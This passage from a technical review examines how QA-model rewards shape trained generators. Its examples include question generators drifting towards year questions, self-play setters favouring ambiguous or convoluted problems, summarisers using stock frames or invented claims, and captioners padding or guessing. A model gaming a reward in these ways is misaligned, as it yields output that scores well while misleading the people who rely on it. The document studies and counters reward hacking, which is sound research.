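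| Zhu and Hauff | Yes | Answer match (probability) | SQuAD | Perhaps better: answerability 0.67 to 0.72 |
| Zhu and Hauff | Yes | Confidence | SQuAD | No clear change: answerability 0.67 to 0.66 |
| Xie and colleagues | No | Confidence (with logarithm) | HotpotQA | Much worse: answerability 0.67 to 0.46 |

Answer-match rewards have produced both good and bad results, so including a target answer in the reward does not guarantee better questions. Only one experiment is documented to have produced very many year questions. It is also the only one in which the generator chose what to ask about, the only one on HotpotQA, and the only one with a logarithm in the reward, so the table alone can't show which of these differences was responsible.

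### How a fixed answer limits the type of question

The bias towards dates may well come from letting the generator choose which answer to ask about. Under an answer-match reward, a generator that asks about years regardless of the target loses reward on every target that isn't a year.

A confidence reward has no such penalty, because it ignores the target. In this case, the generator's earlier training on human questions protects it, because it learned to ask "who" when the target is a person. Year questions about such targets are very rare when reward training starts, so the training hardly amplifies them.

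A worked example shows how large this effect could be. About 8.9% of the answers in SQuAD are dates. Suppose the generator always asks for a date when the target answer is one, and does so for one in a thousand of the other targets. Date questions then make up 9.0% of its output. If training multiplies the odds of a date question for those other targets by 6.5, as happened to year questions in the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the share rises to only 9.5%. In that experiment, where the generator had a free choice of what to ask about, the share of year questions rose from 11.2% to 45.0%.

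When researchers choose the targets, they also largely choose the mix of question types. The generator can then raise its reward only by changing how it words each question, so any shortcuts will probably appear in the wording.

The printed samples fit this account. Hosking and Riedel show one question about the Wesleys from each of six reward-trained generators, and five of the six begin with "who". These include "who in anglicans?" and "who were two western methodist practices?", which keep the form of a question about a person but make little sense. The question about the Grainger Market from Yuan and colleagues uses the year 1954 as a clue, not as the answer. In an example from Zhang and Bansal, the target answer is the philosopher John Locke, who supported a principle that others opposed. Their starting generator asked "who opposed the principle of enlightenment?", which is nearly the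 reverse of the correct question but still asks for a person. The researchers selected all of these examples, so they only illustrate the point.

*Let Me Know What to Ask* provides more systematic evidence about question words. Kang, Puerto San Roman and Myaeng (2019) trained a classifier to predict which one a person had used in SQuAD, such as "who", "when" or "what".

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
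| --- | --- |
| Passage only | 56.0% |
| Passage and the answer's entity type | 56.6% |
| Passage with the answer marked | 73.3% |
| Passage with the answer marked, and its entity type | 73.8% |

The passage alone did little to help the classifier predict the question word. Always guessing "what" would have been right for about 58% of the training questions, although the comparison is a little unfair because Kang and colleagues trained the classifier on a more even mix of question words. Adding the answer raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points. Adding the answer's entity type, labelled by a separate program, made almost no difference, possibly because many answers are not names, dates or other types the program recognises.

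An accuracy of 73.8% means the answer does not completely determine the question word, but many of the errors probably involve words that suit the same answer. When a person had written a "which" question, the full system of Kang and colleagues used "which" only 1.5% of the time, and "what" would often have worked as well. A question with the answer 1891 can likewise begin with "when", "what year" or "in which year". The answer therefore determines the type of thing a question asks for more reliably than it determines the first word.

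An answer-aware generator could still drift in a milder way, by switching from "when" to "what year" whenever the target answer is a year, perhaps because the QA model is more confident with the second wording. The phrase "what year" would then become more common without the generator asking about dates more often. None of the four groups reports a count that would show this.

### Other possible explanations

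The cleanest comparison is between the two experiments with a confidence reward, and they differ in at least four other ways.

- **The logarithm.** It makes the reward rise steeply as the QA model approaches certainty. Zhu and Hauff left it out, so their generator had much less reason to look for questions that made the QA model almost certain.
- **The passages.** A SQuAD passage is a whole paragraph, so it is more likely to mention several years than the few HotpotQA sentences that Xie and colleagues used.
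- **The QA model.** It gave exactly the right answer to 80.28% of human questions on SQuAD and 70.60% on HotpotQA, so its confidence may also have been a better guide on SQuAD.
- **The weight of the reward.** Zhu and Hauff gave the reward a weight of 0.2 and training on human questions a weight of 0.8. When Xie and colleagues trained on all three rewards, they weighted the confidence reward and the training on human questions equally.

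The weight is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Zhang and Bansal gave their reward a weight of 0.97 and still got questions that were useful as training data, although the rewards are on different scales, so the weights aren't directly comparable. Any of the other three differences could have made the confidence reward less harmful on SQuAD, even if the generator had been free to choose its answers.

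In *Ask to Learn*, Scialom and Staiano also trained a question generator without giving it a target answer. They wanted questions that a curious reader might ask after reading a sentence, so the answer should not be in that sentence but might be nearby. Their reward was the QA model's confidence given the surrounding paragraph, minus its confidence given the sentence alone.

On SQuAD data, training raised the question-answering model's confidence for the paragraph from 52.1% to 56.0% and lowered it for the sentence from 57.9% to 55.9%, as intended. Three English speakers rated 50 samples from 1 to 5, and their ratings changed little. Relevance rose from 2.54 to 2.65, and soundness (whether the question made sense) fell from 3.21 to 3.09. Scialom and Staiano report no drift towards questions about years.

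This is only weak evidence against the idea that a free choice of answer is enough to cause the drift, for two reasons. First, the subtraction removes part of the advantage of year questions. If the sentence and the paragraph each contain a single year, the QA model will be confident about both, and the two terms nearly cancel out. Second, Scialom and Staiano chart only the first word of each question, so a question that begins with "what year" would count as a "what" question, and their chart could not show the change that Xie and colleagues found.

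Their results on a second dataset, QuAC, are more like those of Xie and colleagues. QuAC consists of conversations in which one person asks questions about a text that only the other can see. Training should have lowered the QA model's confidence for the source text, which does not contain the answer, but it raised it, in one setting from 48.9% to 57.5%. Scialom and Staiano suggest this may be because the QA model had learned only from answerable questions. The QA model that Xie and colleagues used had the same weakness.

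### A comparison that would test the explanation

One could test whether letting the generator choose the answer matters by repeating the experiment by Xie and colleagues with two versions of the generator, only one of which would receive a target answer with each passage. Both would train on HotpotQA with the same confidence reward, QA model and weights. Several training runs of each version would show how much the results vary by chance.

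The main measurement would be the share of questions that ask for a year. If the drift happens because the generator can choose its own answer, this share should rise sharply in the version without targets. In the version with targets, it should stay close to the share of targets that are years. Targets that are people or places would be especially informative. If the generator starts asking for years even when its target is a person, then fixing the answer protects against the drift much less than argued above. If the share hardly rises in either version, the original result may have been specific to one training run.

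A third version could receive the targets and train on an answer-match reward. This would show whether giving the generator a target is enough, or whether the reward must also depend on the target. People should rate all the questions without seeing the targets, so that "answerable" means the same thing for every version.

An easier test of the explanation would use the answer-aware generator that Zhu and Hauff have already trained on a confidence reward. Anyone with its output could count the year questions before and after training. A large rise would be strong evidence against the explanation. No rise would be weaker evidence for it, because the dataset and the missing logarithm could also account for that result.

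## Language models rewarded for questions that other models find hard

Some researchers reverse the usual reward and train a generator to write questions that another model gets wrong or answers inconsistently. They use these questions to test or train strong models. This reward is low for an easy question about the only year in a passage. But a model may fail because a question is hard, ambiguous or unanswerable, and counting failures does not distinguish these cases.

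### Turning failures into a reward

The simplest method is to ask a model the same question several times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the answers vary. Let p be the share of answers that match the correct answer or, if that isn't known, the most common answer.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, use the share of failures, 1 − p, as the reward. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, and Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, instead favour questions for which p is about one half:

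$$R_{\text{R-Zero}} = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \qquad R_{\text{SPICE}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(p(1-p) - 0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

| p | 1 − p | R-Zero | SPICE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | – | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

With 1 − p, a question that no model can answer gets the highest reward. A reward that peaks when p is one half avoids this if p is the share of correct answers, but in R-Zero p measures how often the model's answers agree. Suppose the question asks what year Marie Curie discovered radium, and the passage mentions only 1891. If the model always returns "1891", p is 1 and R-Zero's formula gives a reward of 0. If the passage also mentions her Nobel Prize in 1911, and the answers split evenly between the two years,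 the passage still doesn't contain the answer, but the reward is 1, the same as for a sound problem that the model solves half the time.

Huang and colleagues justify the reward's peak at one half with the result that the variance of the solver's score on a question, p(1 − p), sets a lower limit on how far the solver is from the best possible one. This variance is greatest when p is one half. The argument treats p as the chance of a correct answer, so it does not cover questions where the solver's most common answer is wrong.

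### Learning from the questions that QA models missed

Another method is to train a separate reward model to predict which questions QA models will get wrong. *Increasing the Difficulty of Automatically Generated Questions via Reinforcement Learning* (Thorne, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) did this for museums and archives, which need hard tests for AI search tools but can't afford to pay people to write them.

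Their generator was Llama-2-7B-chat, a language model that they first trained on SQuAD to write a question and its answer. It received no target answer, so it could choose what to ask about. The reward came from the following steps:

1. Three QA models answered about 8,000 human-written SQuAD questions. The number of models that got a question wrong, from 0 to 3, was its difficulty score.
2. The researchers paired questions about the same passage that had different scores, which gave about 8,400 pairs for training.
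3. They trained a reward model to score the harder question in each pair above the easier one.
4. They trained the generator to raise this score, using a policy-gradient method called PPO that limits the size of each update. If the output had the wrong format, or its answer was not unique in the passage, a reward of R became −|R|.

On held-out pairs, the reward model picked the harder question 70.7% of the time. A version trained without the passage did so 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of what the model had learned about difficulty therefore came from the question alone. Thorne and colleagues did not identify which features it used.

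The table shows how often the three QA models gave exactly the right answer. It includes only generated questions that passed the format checks and that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both judged answerable.

| Questions | Share that passed | DeBERTa | RoBERTa | RetroReader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by people | – | 68% | 68% | 65% |
| Generated before training on difficulty | 49% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 61.6% |
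| Generated after training on difficulty | 54% | 60.1% | 60.6% | 58.2% |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 5 percentage points, so the questions became somewhat harder for the three QA models. But these models had also supplied the difficulty labels, and the experiment does not show that the questions were harder for other models or for people.

There is no sign that the generator achieved this by writing more unanswerable questions that the two judges missed. In a human evaluation with 50 passages, annotators confirmed the generator's own answer for 52% of the questions, both before and after training on difficulty. They found some valid answer for 60% before and 64% after. With so few questions, a change of ten points could be due to chance. The two judges assessed many more questions and agreed that about 20% of the correctly formatted ones were unanswerable, both before and after training.

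Unanswerable questions were still the main failure of every generator that Thorne and colleagues trained. For example, given a passage about an explorer who represented the Ming dynasty, one generator produced a question about what the dynasty represented. Training on difficulty did not cause this problem, but it was unlikely to fix it, because the reward model, like the QA models behind earlier rewards, had been trained only on answerable questions.

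The generators also took a disproportionate share of their answers from the beginning of the passage, as SQuAD's annotators did. They had this bias before training on difficulty. Llama-2 showed less of it when it had not trained on SQuAD, so the generators probably copied it from the human questions. Thorne and colleagues do not report answer types, so it is unknown whether the share of questions about years changed.

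### Models that set problems for each other

Since 2025, researchers have mostly used difficulty rewards in self-play, in which a generator sets problems and a solver learns by answering them. Both usually start as the same language model. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a forerunner, the problems are coding tasks, and running the code gives the correct answer. R-Zero applies the idea to mathematics without any such check. Each round has three steps:

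1. The generator writes problems, and the solver answers each one ten times. The generator then trains on the R-Zero reward, minus a penalty for repetition.
2. The trained generator writes 8,000 more problems. The researchers keep those for which three to seven of the ten answers match the most common one, and treat that answer as correct.
3. The solver trains on the remaining problems, with a reward of 1 for giving the answer treated as correct and 0 for any other.

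The repetition penalty groups problems in a batch if their BLEU score is above 0.5. It then subtracts the group's share of the batch from each problem's reward, so a problem in a group that makes up half the batch loses 0.5. This catches repeated wording but can miss repeated types of question. "In what year was Marie Curie born?" and "In what year was Niels Bohr born?" have a BLEU score of about 0.43, so they would count as different.

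A problem in the wrong format gets no reward, but nothing directly checks whether a problem makes sense. Huang and colleagues argue that the filter in step 2 helps, because very low agreement often means a problem is ambiguous or badly posed. An ambiguous problem that splits the answers evenly would still pass the filter.

R-Zero raised the average score of a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, but the score fell to 46.5 in the fourth. With an untrained generator, the solver reached only 45.0, so training the generator on difficulty helped. The score was 45.8 without the repetition penalty and 47.4 without the filter, compared with 49.1 with both.

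The problems became harder. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the first-round solver got 59.0% of first-round problems right but 47.0% of third-round problems. Over the same rounds, the share of correct labels in the solver's training data fell from 79.0% to 63.0%.

This differs from what happened with the year questions. The reward still led to harder problems, but the solver's majority vote was right less often. Some of the wrong labels may come from flawed problems rather than hard ones, and comparing answers with GPT-4o's cannot distinguish the two. Huang and colleagues did not count problem types, so there is no evidence that one type became dominant.

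Wrong labels do not fully explain the later decline either. In another check, which used Gemini's answers to judge whether labels were correct, the smallest model began to get worse when 70.6% of its labels were correct. The 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until its label accuracy had fallen to 48.8%. Huang and colleagues suspect that training on a model's own output reduces variety or amplifies its biases, but they did not measure this.

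### Gains that may owe little to the difficulty reward

*Self-Questioning Language Models* uses a coarser reward. The solver answers each problem four times, and the generator gets a reward of 1 only when some, but not all, of the answers match. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. The higher figures are the best scores reached in 100 training steps, so they would not show a later decline like the one in R-Zero.

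Most of this gain did not depend on training the generator. When only the solver was trained, accuracy still reached 93.4% on multiplication and 56.3% on equations. The difference from also training the generator was within the variation between runs on multiplication. It was larger than that on equations, but only when the generator was trained every fifth step. Training it every step or every tenth step gave slightly lower scores on equations than not training it at all. These results are therefore weak evidence on whether the reward produced better problems.

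In the paper, problems written one at a time during training were more diverse than 6,400 problems written in advance. But the two sets differed both in how the model was prompted and in whether the generator was learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

The method does not check whether the problems are reasonable. In one printed sample, the generated problem is 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver gets 3.69 from the division, drops the decimals and answers 235 instead of about 235.69. The solver's answers to such a problem could differ because of rounding, although a single sample does not show that this happened often. If most of the answers contained the same rounding error, the majority vote would reinforce it.

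### Taking the answers from documents

SPICE deals with wrong labels by giving the generator a document that the solver can't see. The generator writes a question and takes the answer from the document. It gets the SPICE reward if its output has a valid format, and −0.1 otherwise.

In one published example, the document gives the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the distance from Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the generator produces a question about the Moon's diameter. Later, it produces a question about an alien moon that causes perfect eclipses, and the answer is the distance to the star. The later question is legitimately harder because it requires reasoning with proportions, and its answer is correct apart from rounding.

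Other measurements suggest progress. A solver held fixed at an early stage correctly answered 55% of questions from an equally early generator but 35% of those from later generators. When the generator was held fixed instead, the share answered correctly rose from 55% to 85% with later solvers. The 4-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics and general reasoning tests rose from 35.8 to 44.9, compared with 39.5 for R-Zero and 40.7 for a version of SPICE without documents.

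Liu and colleagues also compared rewards within their own system. The average was 40.7 with the failure rate as the reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's reward and 44.9 with theirs. This supports aiming for questions that the solver gets right about half the time. But they do not report the mix of question types or how many questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer. Flawed questions could therefore explain part of the fall in the pass rate.

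### When the generator's problems become ambiguous

Pu and colleagues measured what happens when a self-play system accepts flawed problems. Their generator wrote Python programs, and the solver had to predict each program's output. In some runs, a filter ran each program twice and accepted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times.

The solver's accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% with the filter. Without the filter, it fell below 1%, whether the solver's reward came from the true output or from agreement among its own answers. The training data filled with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering or how Python displays decimals. A solver can't reliably predict such outputs, so these programs can earn a high reward for difficulty without being useful problems.

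As with the year questions, the generator's output got worse under a reward that did not measure whether a question had a clear answer. Ambiguity raises the difficulty reward by making the solver fail, whereas the confidence reward was high when the QA model was sure. Because Pu and colleagues used a difficulty reward in every run, their experiment does not show how much of the harm came from the reward and how much from accepting bad programs.

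They then repeated the experiment in a small programming language whose programs always give one output. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for correct answers stayed near their starting accuracy of 53%, at 50% and 58%. Solvers rewarded for agreement among their own votes fell to 38% and 18%, even though the problems were unambiguous.

The damage can be hard to see at first. When the filter let through 5% of the bad Python programs, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44. But accuracy on separate test problems did not collapse until the filter let through 40%.

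### The closest parallel to the year questions

Even when every answer is fully checked, a generator can drift towards one type of problem. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The generator received a theorem that the solver had not yet proved and wrote an easier, related statement, which the solver then tried to prove eight times. The generator's reward was 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeeded, but it was 0 if every attempt failed or if the statement was among the easiest 30% in the batch. False statements earned nothing because they have no proof.

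With this reward alone, the generator increasingly wrote theorems whose conclusion was a chain of statements joined by "or". Fewer than 10% of the target theorems had such a conclusion, but the share among generated theorems rose above 80%. The generated conclusions also became nearly ten times as long as those of the target theorems. The generator produced many more problems of suitable difficulty, but the extra problems did not help the solver prove more of the targets.

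Like the rise in "what year" questions, this is a measured shift towards one simple feature when the reward is computed from another model's answers. Quality suffered in a different way here, because the problems were provable but convoluted.

The system improved despite the shift. Extrapolating from their results, Bailey and colleagues estimated that the solver would eventually prove 65.5% of the target theorems with the difficulty reward alone, well above their estimate for ordinary reinforcement learning on those theorems. A generator that was never trained did worse than one trained on difficulty alone, even though its problems could not drift.

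To prevent the shift, the researchers added a third model, the Guide, which scores each problem for clarity and relevance to the target theorem. The generator's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by this score. With the Guide, the share of conclusions containing "or" stayed close to that in the target theorems, and the estimated final success rate rose by 1.6 percentage points to 67.1%. This gain is small, given that the estimate varied by about 1.1% when the researchers refitted it to half the data, but the version with the Guide was ahead throughout training.

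The Guide's instructions favour simple conclusions, so it predictably suppressed long chains of "or". Bailey and colleagues wrote these instructions after looking for flaws in the problems generated during a long test run, so the method still relied on people to notice what had gone wrong.

A generator can also settle on a single level of difficulty. In *CS224R Final Report*, a student project at Stanford, a generator wrote number puzzles and received a small bonus for variety, but its output lost all randomness and concentrated on one difficulty. The model solving the puzzles averaged 40.5% accuracy, compared with 59.0% when it trained on a fixed set of puzzles.

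### Guards in later systems

Several successors to R-Zero keep its basic loop. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for disagreement among several solvers. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps R-Zero's uncertainty reward and uses a diagnosis to guide the generator's choice of problems. Both keep a repetition penalty.

Other methods bring in problems from outside the self-play loop. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the generator human-written examples and trains the solver on a mixture of human-written and generated problems of medium difficulty. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) starts from real coding problems that the model cannot solve. Its generator writes an easier version of each problem, then a harder version of the easier one. When the model had 20 attempts at each problem in a coding test, its success rate was 2.5% better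 than with unguided self-play.

*Search Self-play* (2025) tries to separate hard questions from unanswerable ones. The generator benefits when the solver fails to find the target answer by itself, but the solver must be able to give that answer when given retrieved documents. This should exclude many questions that have no answer. It might not exclude the question about radium if the target were 1891. The solver might correctly answer 1898 by itself, which would count as a failure, and then pick 1891 from a document that mentions no other year.

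## QA rewards for summaries, captions, search queries and sub-questions

Researchers also use QA models to score summaries, image captions and questions written for other models, and some of these generators have learned shortcuts. For summaries and captions, the usual method is to fix a set of questions in advance and reward a text if a QA model can answer them from it. This prevents the generator from filling its output with easy questions, as the one in Xie and colleagues' experiment did, but it can still pad the text, guess at details or repeat a formula that usually earns some reward.

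Using a fixed set of questions adds another possible source of bias. Suppose a generator summarises a biography of Marie Curie. If most of the scoring questions ask for dates, the generator will learn to include dates at the expense of other facts, even if the QA model is perfect. A QA model that relies on type matching adds a separate bias, because it can answer "In what year did Curie move to Paris?" from any summary whose only year is 1891, even one that never mentions Paris. A better QA model would not give credit for an unrelated mention of 1891, but the generator would still favour dates because of the questions.

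### Summaries scored by questions about names

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, trained a generator to summarise news articles. They made each scoring question by blanking out a name in a sentence from the article. A BERT model trained on SQuAD then looked for the missing name in the summary. One score was the F1 between the model's answer and the name, and the other was the probability the model gave to the name. The paper calls this probability "confidence", but it depends on the right answer, so it is a kind of answer-match reward.

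Before training, the researchers compared these scores with human ratings of existing summaries. The probability of the right name had a rank correlation of 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance, compared with 0.13 and 0.18 for the word-overlap measure ROUGE-L.

They then trained generators on ROUGE-L alone and on mixtures of ROUGE-L with the two QA scores. Some generators also trained on texts that had no human summary, for which only the QA scores could supply a reward. Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 articles from 1 to 10:

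| Reward used in training | Readability | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting generator) | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L alone | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| ROUGE-L and QA scores, equal weights | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| ROUGE-L and QA scores, weights fitted to human ratings | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Fitted weights, plus social media posts without summaries | 6.60 | 6.26 |
| Fitted weights, plus validation articles without summaries | 6.40 | 6.75 |
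| Fitted weights, plus test articles without summaries | 6.89 | 6.80 |
| For comparison: summaries written by people | 7.27 | 7.40 |

The ROUGE-L reward produced the worst summaries, which often began sensibly and then turned into meaningless text. All five generators with QA scores in their reward wrote significantly more relevant summaries than the starting generator. None wrote more readable summaries, and three wrote significantly less readable ones.

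This result is better than Xie and colleagues', and it fits their rule that a reward helps if it agrees with human judgement. But the QA scores had little chance to do harm. Training raised the average probability of the right name from 40.1% to at most 42.1%, and the training loss gave equal weight to the reward and to copying human summaries. The result doesn't show what would happen if training raised the score much further.

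Every question asks for a name, so a summary that lists the people involved in a strike could outscore one that explains why they went on strike. Scialom and colleagues did not count the names in the summaries, so it is unknown whether training increased their number.

### One sentence pattern for every article

The summariser in *The Summary Loop* (Laban, Hsi and colleagues, 2021) did learn a stock pattern. The system needs no human summaries. It blanks out the 15 most distinctive words of an article wherever they occur, and a BERT model tries to fill the blanks using the generated summary. Coverage is the share of blanks it fills correctly. A separate language model scores fluency, and the summary must stay within a set length.

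The BERT model fills 33.4% of the blanks correctly with no summary at all, by guessing from the rest of the article. Laban and colleagues therefore subtract this share from the score:

$$\text{score}(S) = 5\,[C(S) - C(\varnothing)] + F(S)$$

Here C(S) is the coverage with summary S, C(∅) is the coverage with an empty summary, and F(S) is the fluency score. Subtracting C(∅) makes the scores easier to interpret, but it can't change what the generator learns, because the reward baseline is the score of another summary of the same article and C(∅) cancels out.

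During training, the generator sometimes wrote every summary in the form "X talks with Y about the Z", filling the three slots with names and keywords from the article. These summaries earned a small but positive coverage score, although they were often false. Laban and colleagues call this frame filling. As with the many questions about years, a formula that reliably earned reward displaced more varied writing.

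The weakness was in the questions rather than the QA model, which filled in keywords that were missing from the article. A blank tests whether the summary supplies a distinctive word, but hardly tests whether X and Y really talked. Frame filling therefore games the score, and does not show that the generator learned a correlation from a training dataset.

To stop frame filling, the researchers kept the last 100 summaries and checked whether any word appeared at the same position in more than half of them. A summary with such a word lost 2 points, slightly more than a typical human summary in their main dataset earns for coverage (5 × 0.392 = 1.96). Similar penalties applied to repeated phrases and unfinished sentences. In the finished models, 2.5% of summaries triggered the penalty for frame filling, 2% for repetition and 5% for unfinished sentences.

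Removing the pattern did not make the summaries accurate. The first author checked 200 summaries from each of three systems, without knowing which system had written them, and 24% of the Summary Loop's contradicted the article. Two systems trained on human summaries had rates of 11% and 31%, so the reward may not have caused these errors. But the Summary Loop's coverage averaged 0.404, slightly above the 0.392 of human summaries, so a summariser can match people on coverage while contradicting the article in about a quarter of its summaries.

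### Scores that track copying

Checking a measure against human ratings can miss this kind of weakness. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) examines FactCC and DAE, two automatic measures of whether a summary is faithful to its article. Both are classifiers rather than QA models, and the researchers did not train a generator on them, so the results apply to QA rewards only by analogy.

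FactCC and DAE both correlated more strongly with how much a summary copied from the article than with human ratings of the summary. The researchers measured copying by density, the average length of the passages taken word for word from the article. FactCC had a correlation of 0.59 with density and 0.36 with human ratings. For DAE, the figures were 0.76 and 0.38.

Copied sentences are usually accurate, so this shortcut works well on a broad mix of summaries. The table shows how often each measure picked the more faithful of two summarisation systems. The last column covers only systems that copied little but that people rated as faithful.

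| Measure | All pairs of systems | Faithful systems that copied little |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Density alone | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| New classifier trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

On the systems that copied little, the two measures did worse than chance. The new classifier used the same kind of training data as FactCC but could not easily rely on density. It did better, which suggests that relying on copying caused many of the two measures' errors. A generator trained on FactCC or DAE would probably learn to copy more.

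*On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022) argues more broadly against measures like these, which score a text without a human reference. They work like generation models, so they favour text from similar models and can give lower scores to better text written by people. The paper recommends using them to understand how a model behaves, not to measure progress.

### Summaries that serve as memory

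In newer work, the summary is written for another language model. A model that works on a long task can't fit everything it has seen into its input, so researchers train a generator to maintain a short memory. In *Memory-R1* (2025), the generator adds, updates or deletes entries after each turn of a conversation. Its reward depends on whether a fixed model then answers a question correctly from the memory. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) trains a generator to summarise a student's past answers, and the reward is high if another model can predict the student's responses from the summary.

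Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, describe how a generator could exploit such a reward. Their reward is based on how much the summary z helps a scoring model predict the target answer Y:

$$\log q(Y \mid z) - \log q(Y)$$

where q is the probability that the scoring model gives to the answer. They argue that a generator can raise this reward by inventing plausible text that happens to go with the right answer. Suppose it summarises scientific papers, and a later question asks whether the new method beat the old one. If the answer is nearly always yes, the generator can write "the new method performed better" without finding this in the paper. The source of the error would then be a correlation in the data, and a better QA model would not remove it.

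Subtracting log q(Y) does not prevent this, because the term doesn't depend on the summary and so acts only as a reward baseline. Jeong and colleagues therefore add a second reward for a close statistical link between the new summary and its source material (the previous summary and the latest input). They report that the full method keeps closer to the facts than ordinary reinforcement learning, training on examples or prompting. Their argument about invention is theoretical, so it establishes that the prediction reward allows invented text, but not how often a generator would produce it.

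Writing long summaries is a simpler way to exploit these rewards. In *SUMONE* (2026), a language model reconstructs hidden parts of the history from the summary, and a judge scores how much the model recovers and how much of its reconstruction is correct. A summary can score well most easily by keeping nearly everything, so the final reward includes a deduction for length. The paper says the reward may favour long summaries, but does not describe a run that collapsed.

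### Captions scored by a model that can't see the image

For image captions, *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a good caption lets someone who can't see the image answer questions about it. For each image, a large vision model writes multiple-choice questions, such as "What color is the frisbee?", and the generator, a vision model with 3 billion parameters, writes several captions. A text-only language model answers the questions from each caption, and its accuracy is that caption's reward.

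Some questions can be answered without the image, from common sense or the question's wording. Such a question adds about the same reward to every caption of an image, so the captioning model learns nothing from it. The researchers kept only questions that a small vision model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it, which left about 75,000 images.

They compared this reward with two rewards from vision models that judged the captions directly. To evaluate the captions, a text-only model answered questions from 11 standard tests:

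| Caption generator | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 3-billion-parameter model before training | 39.9 |
| Trained on the score of a specialised judge (UnifiedReward) | 38.4 |
| Trained on the score of a general vision model as judge | 42.5 |
| Trained on the QA reward | 48.3 |
| For comparison: 72-billion-parameter model, not trained on any of these rewards | 48.3 |

The judge UnifiedReward favoured short captions, probably because it had been trained on short ones, and the generator's captions shrank until it wrote only ":description". The other judge favoured long captions, and the generator wrote long passages unrelated to the image. Xing and colleagues describe no such collapse under the QA reward.

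The evaluation in the table is almost the same task as the reward, so the high score partly measures how well training optimised that reward. A second experiment is more informative. The researchers trained new vision models on different captions for the same images and tested them on questions about images they could see. For one dataset, average accuracy was 58.7 with captions from the generator trained on the QA reward and 56.7 with the dataset's own captions. For another, the figures were 59.9 and 57.1. The generator's captions therefore contained useful information and were not just suited to one text-only model.

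### Guesses, padding and option letters

The text-only model is known to prefer certain options in a multiple-choice list, so Xing and colleagues shuffle the options each time and average over several questions. The generator scored 47.3 on a group of five tests with one question per caption, and 48.4 with four. The researchers attribute the lower score to the text-only model's preference for certain options. But the generator can't see or influence the order of the options, so it can't exploit this preference. After random shuffling, the preference mostly adds noise to the reward, and averaging reduces noise from any source.

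A more serious weakness is that the reward can favour guessing. Suppose the generator can't identify the frisbee's colour, but red would be right 40% of the time. If the caption omits the colour, the text-only model has to guess among, say, four options and is right about 25% of the time. Writing "red frisbee" raises the expected accuracy to 40%, even though the claim is more likely false than true. A false detail that no question asks about usually doesn't lower the reward.

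*CCCaption* (2026) lists overly long descriptions and severe hallucinations among the problems that reinforcement learning has caused in captioning. It rewards correctness as well as completeness. This criticism applies to captioning with reinforcement learning in general, so it isn't direct evidence against the QA reward.

Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *CapRL++*, extend the method to video and guard against both kinds of bias. To discourage captions that include everything a question might ask about, they add a bonus for captions of up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). The bonus shrinks for longer captions and reaches zero at 3,072 tokens. They also use several models to write the questions, because a single model may neglect some topics. If it rarely produced questions about the mood of a scene, for example, the generator would get little reward for describing mood.

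Shuffling the answer options and replacing the text-only model could not correct such a gap in the questions. Using several question writers helps only if their habits differ.

### Questions that only a machine will read

When a generator writes questions or search queries only for another model to answer, odd wording is less clearly a failure. Ishii, Wilie and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Question Rewriting in Conversational Question Answering*, trained a generator to rewrite questions from a conversation so that they stand alone, the same task that Chen and colleagues used. They rewarded the generator with the F1 score between the QA model's answer and the correct one.

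One of the paper's examples is a clear success. The generator turned "When?" into "When was the Excommunication published?", and F1 rose from 0.61 to 1. In another, a girl is angry because her sister's crying drowns out her singing. The generator turned "Why?" into "Why is she feeling?", which doesn't make sense, but F1 still rose from 0.82 to 0.98. Something in the new wording helped the QA model, so the question earned a higher reward even without the word "angry".

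Ishii and colleagues remark that rewrites people consider better are not necessarily better for machines, a point they take from two earlier studies and did not test themselves. In one of these studies, Buck and colleagues (2018) trained a generator to turn queries phrased as statements into questions that suited a QA system. If only the QA system uses the rewrites, the reward measures exactly what the researchers want, and strange wording is harmless. It becomes a problem when people have to read the questions or someone replaces the QA model.

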